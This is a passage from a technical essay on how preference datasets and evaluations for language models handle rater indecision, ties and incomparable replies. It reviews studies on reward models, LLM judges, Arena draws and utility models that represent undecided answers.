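They then trained reward models and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the reply it scored higher an average win probability of 79% when the raters agreed on a winner, and still gave it 66% when most raters declared a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict the average helpfulness score. Its scores for the two replies differed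 by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some raters significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters declared a tie.

Models that give each reply a single score also couldn't identify divisive pairs from the gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random non-divisive pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each reply scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as the standard models at predicting which reply people preferred. So the individual labels contain some information about disagreement, and developers can use it with little loss of accuracy.

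Disagreement between people isn't the same as indecision within one person, though. If two raters always prefer short replies and two always prefer long ones, all four may have complete preferences, yet they disagree as much as possible about a pair with one short and one long reply. Four raters who find two replies incomparable might all choose "tie" and appear to agree. Zhang and colleagues also left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, where raters would be especially likely to be undecided. Their results show that a single score hides variation among raters, but not how much of that variation comes from people who had no preference.

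*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether answers express preferences before combining them, because people sometimes answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in the same rater's answers was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that developers currently treat noise as signal. The reversals also show that removing these raters, like deleting "irrational" survey respondents, can change the results.

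### Training only on clear winners

Many developers avoid these problems by training only on pairs with a large margin, which is the difference between the two replies' scores from a reward model or a judge model. A good deal of experimental evidence supports this practice.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares pairs of replies from different points in the reward distribution. Pairing a reply two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it gave the best results in most cases. When the replies were two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean, the trained version of Llama 3 had a length-controlled win rate of only 34.63% against a reference model, as scored by a judge model and adjusted for reply length. This was significantly lower than with wider margins. The same pattern appears in image generation. In *Towards Self-Improvement of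 Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO learned fastest and performed best with the widest-margin pair for each prompt, worst with the narrowest, and in between with all six possible pairs.

Filtering can also greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, report an improvement of roughly 3% in repeated rounds of DPO while using only a quarter of the newly generated pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum margins from one point to five. The strictest filter kept 1,815 pairs and the loosest 148,764, but the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. The strictness of the filter therefore made little difference, but the experiment had no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped. The paper does cite a 2024 comparison in which filtering was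 better than training on all pairs.

The way DPO scales its updates may explain these results. The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the model's current gap in favour of the recorded winner. This factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.05 when it is three. If the recorded winner of a close pair is arbitrary, the gap tends to stay small, so the pair keeps producing large updates in an arbitrary direction.

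The same formula can support the opposite policy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends choosing pairs with small gaps because they provide the strongest learning signal. That makes sense if the label records a real preference that the model hasn't learned yet, but not if the rater had no preference, and a small gap can occur in either case. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on examples that were too difficult lowered the win rate by 9.4%. But it defined difficulty as high loss on held-out data, which could come from a bad label or from a correct one that the model was too weak to learn.

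A pair's usefulness also depends on how developers use it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes existing filters for treating quality as a property of the data alone and ignoring the model and the training objective. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that small-margin pairs could destabilize training with a preference loss but were still useful for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a reply. A method that used clear pairs for the preference loss and small-margin pairs for supervised fine-tuning consistently outperformed DPO on three benchmarks.

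This approach might suit our rater better than deletion. If she picks A+ and B equally often, a model that imitates her choices would learn to produce both, without learning that either is better. Nobody seems to have tested this on pairs that raters found incomparable.

A filter based on scores is a poor way to find those pairs. With the scores from our first example, a minimum margin of one point would remove both comparisons with B and keep A+ over A, which amounts to deletion. But if a reward model has learned from other prompts to put B three points below A, the filter would keep that pair as a clear win for A. It would also remove a comparison between two nearly identical replies that a rater finds equally good.

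The case for filtering is strong if the aim is to get a higher win rate from a fixed training method. But win rates usually come from a judge model that compares one reply from each system, so one couldn't tell from them whether a model had almost stopped producing replies like B.

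## Effects on the evaluation of models

Developers who use a judge model to compare replies usually check whether they can trust it by measuring how often it agrees with people. Leaving out the comparisons that people couldn't settle raises the measured agreement and can change which model ranks first. If all the test questions have clear answers, the evaluation also doesn't show what a model does when there isn't one.

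### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported agreement both ways in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that did most to establish the use of language models as judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. People and GPT-4 compared pairs of replies to them, and both could declare a tie. These are the figures for the first question of each conversation:

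| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random answers | 33% | 50% |

Guessing explains part of the increase, because a judge that guesses between two verdicts is right more often than one that guesses between three. It doesn't explain all of it, because with ties included, GPT-4 covered 49% of the distance between random answers and perfect agreement, and without them it covered 70%.

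The rest of the increase depends on which comparisons are excluded. The 85% figure leaves out every comparison in which at least one of the two, GPT-4 or the person, declared a tie. If those were a third of all comparisons, GPT-4 and the person must have agreed in only about 28% of them for overall agreement to be 66%.

Zheng and colleagues also counted a tie when swapping the order of the two replies changed GPT-4's verdict. Leaving out ties therefore removed some of the judge's inconsistencies as well as people's undecided answers. A judge could raise its score with ties excluded by declaring ties on harder pairs. If it declared a tie on every pair except the ten easiest, that score would depend only on those ten.

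The 85% still accurately measures how often the judge picks the same winner as a person when both pick one. It doesn't measure what the judge does with replies A and B, which our rater can't rank. Always declaring A the winner doesn't lower a judge's score if the developers have dropped every pair that people called a tie.

### How a forced answer can favour the wrong judge

A form without a tie button produces no ties to leave out, but a person's forced answer may still be a poor standard for evaluating an LLM judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. They call all the answers a rater considers reasonable her response set. If she is asked whether A or B is better, her response set might be "A" alone, "B" alone, or both.

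They set out a model of how raters get from a response set to a forced answer in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). Let $\theta$ be the shares of raters who hold each response set, and $O$ the shares who give each forced answer. The matrix $F$ holds the probability of each forced answer given each response set. If raters make no mistakes, then

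$$O = F\theta.$$

(The full model includes a second matrix for mistakes such as overlooking a reasonable answer.) Suppose that 30% of raters consider only A a reasonable answer, 20% only B, and 50% both. When raters in the last group have to choose, they pick A 80% of the time, perhaps because it comes first on the screen. Then

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

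So 70% of the forced answers are for A. Suppose two judge models each answer the question many times, because a model's answer can vary between attempts. Judge 1 has the same response sets as the raters, but when it considers both answers reasonable, it picks B 80% of the time. Judge 2 never considers both reasonable. It answers "only A" 70% of the time and "only B" 30%.

| | Only A | Only B | Both | Forced answers for A | Consider A reasonable | Consider B reasonable |
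|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Judge 2 does better on forced answers because it agrees with the raters' majority and matches their proportions exactly. Judge 1 does better on response sets because it rates each answer as reasonable exactly as often as the raters do, while Judge 2's response sets don't reflect that most raters would accept B. The ranking reverses because Judge 1 and the raters tend to make opposite choices when forced to pick one answer.

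Nobody could discover this from the forced answers, because the raters and Judge 2 both pick A 70% of the time, even though half of the raters would accept either answer and Judge 2 never would. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, one can recover their response sets from their forced answers only if the form has a separate option for every possible response set. They also prove that two measures of a judge's performance can rank some pair of judges in opposite orders unless one measure always rises with the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

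To see how much this matters, they simulated raters and judges. Measures that compare single "correct" labels became unreliable when raters and judges had opposite habits under forced choice. They therefore recommend that developers who have only forced choices compare the whole distribution of answers. This is better than comparing majorities, but it wouldn't help with our two judges, since Judge 2 already has the right distribution.

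Mistakes by raters mattered less in the simulations than one might expect. If a rater misreads a reply, every judge is compared with the same faulty label, so the ranking of the judges often stays the same. By contrast, habits in answering forced-choice questions also affect the judges' answers, and these habits can differ between judges. Decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole simulated population for about 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested.

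In the published paper, Guerdan and colleagues apply the approach to 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They find that forced-choice validation can select a judge that performs as much as 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. That is the largest gap they report, so the loss on an ordinary task is probably smaller. But a gap that large matters, and developers can't detect it from the forced answers alone.

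How much weight this result deserves depends partly on the standard used to measure performance. In the earlier version, one test was whether a judge would block the same outputs as people, and an output counted as toxic if a large enough share of raters included "toxic" among their reasonable answers. That standard suits a cautious filter, because there may be good reason to block an output if half the raters would accept the label "toxic", even if few of them would pick it. The standard is less appropriate if the only goal is to predict which answer people will pick, and Judge 2 is the better judge for that purpose.

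The earlier version also shows how hard it is to apply the method to old data. Its case study used existing forced-choice toxicity ratings of comments, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Which judge was best depended on that assumption.

A response set also doesn't directly measure incomparability. Our rater might consider both answers reasonable because she can't rank A and B, because she finds them equally good, or because she thinks "better" could mean two different things. To tell the first two reasons apart, we would again have to ask her to compare A+ with B. But a judge that never accepts both answers is wrong about her in either case.

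### Draws in a ranking of models

Public rankings face the same choice between half-votes and deletion. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then pick the better reply or declare a draw. A rating system turns these "battles" into a score for each model. The best-known such system is Elo, which comes from chess. After a battle between models $a$ and $b$, the rating of model $a$ changes as follows:

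$$r_a \leftarrow r_a + K(y - E_a), \qquad E_a = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_b-r_a)/400}}.$$

Here $E_a$ is the result the ratings predict, $K$ sets the size of the updates, and $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. A draw therefore counts as half a win and moves the two ratings closer together. If $K$ is 20 and model $a$ leads by 100 points, $E_a$ is 0.64, so model $a$ gains 7.2 points from a win and loses 2.8 from a draw.

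This makes sense if a draw shows that the two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether it does, using three sets of real battles:

| Dataset | Battles | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (text) | 106,000 | 55 |
| SearchArena (models that search the web) | 24,000 | 13 |
| VisionArena (questions about images) | 30,000 | 17 |

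Draws make up roughly 30–40% of the battles in each dataset. Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this with Elo and three other rating systems, first counting draws in the usual way and then skipping the update after draws. Both times, they tested the predictions on every battle, including the draws.

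Skipping draws improved the predictions slightly, by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of the Bradley–Terry model, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These figures are relative, and the absolute changes are small. For example, skipping draws raised the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry predictions on SearchArena from 46.3% to 47.3%.

The result is more convincing than its size suggests. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement doesn't come from using less data. Tang and colleagues also set how close two ratings must be for the system to predict a draw, using the value that worked best when draws were included, which should have favoured the usual method. Skipping draws even improved the prediction of draws.

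To see which battles end in a draw, they had GPT-4.1 grade the questions in 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for questions with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. The difference between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly less common when it was very large. If two models draw when asked for the capital of France, it is probably because the question is easy and has one correct answer, so the draw is very little evidence about the models.

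Most of these draws probably aren't cases of incomparability. Two correct answers to an easy factual question are usually much alike, so a visitor who declares a draw is likely to be indifferent. Highly subjective questions, those with a subjectivity of 5, were more likely than others to produce a winner. If incomparability caused many of the draws, these questions should have produced more draws, because replies to them can be good in different ways. The visitors also wrote the questions, so they may know better than a paid rater whether they wanted financial advice or help with reflection.

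This evidence is indirect. Tang and colleagues don't discuss incomparability, and a language model graded the questions. Draws also occur on harder questions. If a third of other battles end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 45% of battles on the easiest questions do. Some of the draws on harder questions could come from people like our rater. Others like her may have closed the page without voting, and the dataset would have no record of them.

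For predicting who will win the next battle, then, deletion has better support than half-vote coding. It is less clear that deletion gives the right ranking. When only two models are compared, the same one leads under either rule, but this isn't true of three. Suppose models P and Q have each had 100 battles against a third model, R:

| | Wins | Losses | Draws | Share of wins after deletion | Share with half-votes |
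|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against R | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| Q against R | 30 | 6 | 64 | 83% | 62% |

Deleting draws ranks Q above P, while counting them as half-votes ranks P above Q. If Q happened to get many easy questions, its draws are weak evidence of its quality, and deletion is the better guess. But if Q tends to answer in the style of reply B and R in the style of reply A, and most visitors can't rank the two, deletion describes only the 36 people who had a preference, and half-votes wrongly record the other 64 as finding the models equally good.

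### Leaving hard comparisons out of a test

Developers also remove undecided answers when they choose the questions for a test. *Omni-Reward*, for example, dropped the samples on which its annotators reached no consensus. There is a good reason to do this if the test accepts only one answer per question. Suppose that 20% of the pairs in a test are like A and B, and that a coin flip decided their labels. A reward model that is right about every other pair would score only 90% on average. The arbitrary labels also make a better model's lead look smaller. Two models that score 90% and 80% on the clear pairs would average 82% and 74% overall.

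But removing these pairs also makes it impossible to test whether a model can identify comparisons that have no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) kept such questions in their study, *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b) a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person prefers.

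Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and tiramisu. If replacing an item with one she prefers always improves a bundle, she prefers pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because she prefers pizza to sushi and burgers to tiramisu. But we can't tell from her ranking whether she prefers pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers. That depends on how much more she likes pizza than sushi, and burgers than tiramisu.

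With rankings of 50 items, the models were almost always right when the ranking determined which bundle was preferred. When it didn't, they gave the correct answer, "can't decide", between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the model and the type of ranking. For rankings with gaps or ties, the prompt had told them to give this answer if there was no preference. Otherwise, they nearly always picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item. All four models did so even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20 or more.

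Hosseini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Two of the models did no better when the ranking was written in ordinary sentences about a person choosing a meal. Giving credit to answers in which the model stated its rule as an assumption raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points. Letting models write code didn't help with these bundles either, because they built the same rule into their programs.

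The wording of the prompt may have contributed. "If there is no preference" isn't quite the same as "if the ranking doesn't settle it", and a model could reasonably answer as if the person does have a preference between the bundles. These questions are also closer to missing comparisons than to incomparability, because the person might know exactly which bundle she wants but hasn't been asked. The models were wrong to supply her answer from a rule she had never stated.

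The models behaved quite differently in another task. Hosseini and colleagues gave them up to 150 separate preferences among 100 items and asked which of two items was preferred. If a chain of stated preferences links the two, the answer follows by transitivity. If there is no chain, the models should say that it can't be determined. These are the shares of correct answers with 150 stated preferences and, for the linked pairs, a chain of length nine:

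| Model | Linked by a chain | No chain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 57% |

If a test contained only pairs linked by a chain, Claude would tie for first with a perfect score. If half of the pairs were unlinked, Claude would come last. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b don't deserve much credit for their high scores on unlinked pairs, because they often stopped searching early and labelled linked pairs incomparable too. A test therefore needs both kinds of pair, since a model could otherwise score well by never abstaining on linked pairs or always abstaining on unlinked ones.

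The form of the question also had a large effect. When Hosseini and colleagues made the task multiple choice, with "not enough information to decide" as an option, all four models were right about every pair without a chain. But Claude's score on pairs with a chain fell from 100% to 33%, because it chose that option even when there was an answer. So how often a model abstains depends partly on the form of the question, as it does for human raters.

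### Models that don't flip the coin

Unlike the bundle questions, which have a correct answer even if it is "can't decide", moral choices often have none, so researchers can only compare models' answers with people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the kidney scenarios that McElfresh and colleagues had used with people. Each model answered the whole series 60 times.

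People went against the majority in 17% of their answers when they had to choose a patient. The eight models for which Dickerson and colleagues report this figure gave the less common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When a coin flip was available, the models rarely chose it, unlike the people in the original pilot. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models, did so much less often than people.

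Dickerson and colleagues also tried other wordings in place of the coin, which let a model answer that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that it needed more information. Some models reacted to the change of wording, but they rarely chose any of these answers. This suggests that they weren't avoiding the coin just because it seemed a frivolous way to allocate a kidney.

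One could object that the comparison is unfair, because 60 answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people, and some of the people McElfresh and colleagues studied never used the coin either. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so it matters whether that system's answers reflect the range of views among people. This is a good reason to want a model that reports disagreement, but it doesn't make each firm answer a mistake. The more informative result is that hardly any of the models hesitated much, even though different companies had trained them.

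These models and those in the bundle study are now fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently. An evaluation in which every question has a clearly better option couldn't show whether they do, because a model that always picks an option and a model that recognizes hard cases can get the same score.

Forced-choice training may teach language models that one option is always better, because every comparison they learn from has a winner. Hosseini and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that current "closed-world training paradigms" push models towards definite answers. But they tested finished models and didn't vary the training. This tendency could also come from ordinary text, or from training that rewards helpful and definite replies, even if no rater was ever undecided.

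Dickerson and colleagues came closer to a test by fine-tuning four smaller open models on the decisions of participants in McElfresh and colleagues' second study who had the option to flip a coin. They used 30 decisions from each participant for training and 10 for testing. None of the models had expressed indecision before fine-tuning, but all of them did so in a substantial share of their answers afterwards. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 45% of participants' answers before fine-tuning and 66% afterwards.

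However, the models were often undecided in different cases from the people. More than 60% of the models' undecided answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable, because whether someone flips the coin depends on the person as well as the patients, and the models' input described only the two patients.

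The experiment shows that models can learn to give undecided answers from data that contain them, but it doesn't show that the models didn't tend to give them before because earlier datasets had left them out. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model on the same comparisons, one with the undecided answers and one with forced choices in their place, and then giving both copies questions on which they are free to abstain.

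## Methods that keep undecided answers

Ghafouri and colleagues say that the field has no tools yet to tell how much an answer reflects a stable preference. A better rating form would help, but the answers it collects are useful only if the learning method can represent them. A system that uses the result also still has to act when no reply is preferred to the others.

### Questions that reveal indecision

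A form with four buttons ("A is better", "B is better", "equally good" and "can't compare") takes hardly longer to fill in than one with two. Most of the extra effort is in explaining the last two buttons. The instructions could tell raters to press "equally good" only if a small improvement to either reply would make them prefer that reply.

Some raters will still press the wrong button, so developers can check any pair, A and B, that a rater says she can't compare. In the small-improvement test, she later compares A+, a slightly better version of A, with both A and B. A fuller version also has her compare B+, a slightly better version of B, with both B and A, to test for a fixed threshold.

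The basic check takes two extra comparisons per pair, and the fuller one takes four. If raters are undecided about a tenth of 10,000 pairs, checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 to 4,000 more comparisons, and someone would have to write the improved versions. A random sample of 400 undecided pairs would be enough to estimate the share that behave like ties to within about five percentage points. The follow-ups should appear among other comparisons, because a rater who sees A+, the improved version of A, straight after A may guess that she is supposed to prefer it.

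Asking the same person the same question twice gives different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what developers can learn from each format. They assume that a rater with no preference picks at random when the form makes her choose. For one pair of replies, let $\mu$ be the share of choices for A minus the share for B, and let $\alpha$ be the share of answers that would be undecided if the form allowed it. Stable disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance between raters in their average answers, counting A as 1, B as −1 and undecided as 0. Forced choices from different people reveal $\mu$, but they only put limits on the other two:

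$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

If 80% of the choices are for A, $\mu$ is 0.6, and between 0 and 40% of the answers could come from undecided raters. If the choices split evenly, all the raters could be undecided, or half could always want A and half always want B. Asking more raters once each doesn't narrow the range.

Repeated questions do, because

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

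where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree with each other and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater disagrees with herself. If these are 50% and 10%, $\tau$ is 0.8 and most of the disagreement is stable. If both are 50%, $\tau$ is zero, and the raters may be either undecided or erratic. An undecided button settles that by measuring $\alpha$ directly. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking further questions or abstaining when $\alpha$ is high, personalizing when only $\tau$ is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise.

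Their guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose we want to be 95% sure of picking the right action for one pair, and both quantities are at least 0.13 from the cutoffs, as in their simulations. By their formulas, 570 answers from a form with an undecided button, 9,100 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 forced choices would be enough. These are worst-case figures, and 512 forced choices and at most 64 of each of the other kinds were enough in the simulations. But preference datasets often hold three to five answers per pair, so developers could realistically estimate only averages over many pairs.

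The simulated data also matched the theory's assumptions. A real rater who remembers her first answer, or who always picks the left-hand reply in hard cases, would seem to have a stable preference. Because $\alpha$ lumps ties together with incomparability, repeats and a single undecided button can't replace the four-button form.

In another format, raters select every reply they would accept. This resembles the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues used to evaluate judge models. One question about five replies can cover ten pairs, and the rater doesn't have to say which accepted reply beats which rejected one. This saves time but leaves more for the learning method to infer. It still doesn't separate ties from incomparability.

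### Raters who press the button to save effort

A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison can earn more per hour by pressing "can't compare" without reading. Removing the button wouldn't make her read, since she could press "A is better" just as quickly, but it would take away an excuse for not reading.

Developers can reduce the time a rater saves by answering without reading the replies if they set a minimum time per pair, as Halevy and colleagues did for each round. A form could also ask for one way in which each reply is better than the other, which is hard to answer without reading both. The form should ask this after every answer, because if it asked only after undecided ones, honest raters might pick a winner to avoid the extra typing.

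Hidden checks can make it unprofitable for raters to skip the reading. Suppose that one pair in ten contains a reply to the wrong question, and that not reading a pair saves a rater time worth 40 cents. The penalty for each missed check then has to be at least $4. More frequent checks would allow a smaller penalty. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be a mistake, because when most raters pick a side, "can't compare" would go unrewarded and raters would learn to guess the majority's choice instead.

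The best incentive for honest answers is a stake in the result. In their 2025 paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues prove that honest answers, including "I can't tell these apart", are best for a person when the system learning from her aims only to serve her. Someone training her own assistant is roughly in this position, but a paid rater isn't, because other people will read the assistant's replies. Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme created such a stake for gambles, but creating one for long texts would be harder.

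### Learning two utilities from the answers

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents a method that can learn from undecided answers. It takes sets of options and the ones a person accepted from each, and fits several utility functions that explain what she accepted. It estimates each function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

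For two replies, let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ under the $i$th of $d$ functions, and let $\sigma_0$ set how often she makes mistakes. The probabilities of her three possible answers are

$$P(\text{only } y_1) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_0}\right), \qquad P(\text{only } y_2) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta_i}{\sigma_0}\right),$$

$$P(\text{both}) = 1 - P(\text{only } y_1) - P(\text{only } y_2).$$

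She is likely to accept only one reply if it is clearly better under every function. With our rater's two utility functions and $\sigma_0 = 0.2$, the model gives these results:

| Replies | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 93% | 0% | 7% | A+ is better |
| A+ and B | 3.4 | −1.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |
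| A and B | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |

Unlike the single-score model's predictions, this is what she told us.

The developers wouldn't know her marks for financial advice and reflection. They would have to infer the functions from her answers, which show how each function orders the replies, but not its scale or whether it is about money.

They also have to choose the number of functions. Benavoli and colleagues start with one and add more until the model's predictions of held-out answers stop improving. With a single function, the formula gives "both" a probability of zero, so one undecided answer requires a second function. That is a problem if the rater meant a tie, because the method assumes that no two options are equally good. With two functions and two identical replies, it predicts "both" half the time and each reply alone a quarter of the time. Developers who use it should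 therefore collect ties separately and model them another way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention interval-valued utilities as another way to model incomplete preferences. These are simpler, but they can lose some of the rater's preferences. If we give each reply the range between its two utilities, A gets 4.5 to 6.5 and A+ gets 4.8 to 7.2. Because the ranges overlap, a rule that requires one range to lie wholly above the other cannot rank even A+ against A.

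### Measured accuracy

Benavoli and colleagues compared their 2023 method with a model that has a single utility function, using five existing datasets in which each item has three measured outcomes. In the 3D printing dataset, for example, the outcomes were roughness, tensile strength and elongation. Given two items, a simulated chooser accepted only one if that item was better on all three outcomes, and otherwise accepted both.

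The single-utility model can't learn from "both", so the researchers completed the data for it in two ways. They either flipped a coin or picked the item that was better on two of the three outcomes. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs:

| Dataset | Several utilities | One utility, majority of outcomes | One utility, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (3D printing) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
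| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The coin-flip comparison probably exaggerates the method's advantage, because the single-utility model was apparently tested on labels that were also completed by coin flip, and no model can predict a coin flip. Compared with the majority rule, which is a fairer baseline, the method was four to six points better on four datasets and two points worse on Slump. The simulated chooser also followed the rule that the method assumes, which real raters may not.

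None of these choices came from people. The kidney studies did record people's coin flips, but every model McElfresh and colleagues fitted represented each person with one way of valuing patients. There may be no published test that compares single-score models with sets of utilities on pairs that people marked as incomparable, though the four-button form would provide the data for one.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for chatbot replies. With $d$ functions and $t$ options, it stores and inverts $d$ matrices with $t^2$ entries each, so 10,000 replies would need 100 million entries per function, though approximations exist for large datasets. A neural network would be closer to an ordinary reward model, but an earlier neural version of the idea did significantly worse on ten simulated benchmarks, often because it couldn't find functions that fitted its training data.

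### A distribution of scores for each reply

Other researchers keep one scale but give each reply a range of possible scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. The paper proves that with hidden context, if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another reply. For our rater, that is 75% for A+, 50% for B and 25% for A, which explains why a single score put B in the middle.

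One method estimates a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In a test on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether replies avoided harm, the method detected the conflict without being told which raters had done which. Marking down replies with uncertain scores also greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred "jailbroken" replies, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request it should refuse.

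Score distributions can reproduce some of our rater's choices, but not all. If half of B's scores are above both versions of A and half are below both, the model predicts that she will choose B half the time against either version and always choose A+ over A. But suppose she also prefers B+ to B and can't rank B+ against either version of A. B+'s scores must then be split the same way. If the scores of B and B+ are independent, B+ scores low while B scores high a quarter of the time, so the model can't give B+ more than a 75% chance of beating B.

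Later work has extended the approach. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings and finds that the predictions have several peaks more often when people disagree more. People can disagree without any of them being undecided, so the peaks don't show indecision. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that methods which capture uncertainty while learning a reward typically ignore it when training a policy on that reward. Its method lowers the reward where annotations vary, although it relies on hand-crafted annotations. Discounting is a sensible precaution against exploiting a bad reward model, but it would penalize B for our rater's indecision and make A+ the winner again.

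### A mixture of orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use several complete rankings instead of one. In their mixture Bradley–Terry model, ranking $k$ governs a choice with probability $\pi_k$ and gives each option a score $r_k$. Within that ranking, a share $\rho_k$ of choices is purely random:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\rho_k}{2} + (1-\rho_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(y_1) - r_k(y_2)\big)\right].$$

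Two equally likely rankings, A+ > A > B and B > A+ > A, can reproduce our rater's forced choices almost exactly. If the scores are far apart and there are no random picks, A+ beats A nearly every time and B wins half its comparisons. The formula returns only a probability of one half for B, as it would for a tie. Developers have to look at the separate rankings to see that both place A+ above A, while one places B last and the other places it first.

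Chawla and colleagues tested the model on choices made by seven open-weight language models, not people. They repeatedly forced the language models to choose between jokes, potential victims in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Almost none of the results fitted a single ranking with independent random errors. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single score in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

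But half-lives have correct answers, so several rankings don't always mean several values. One model placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could be mistaken for a mixture.

They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting doctors and executives. But these answers were pooled from many people, so each person could have had a complete ranking. The comparison with a single score on held-out data covered only the language models.

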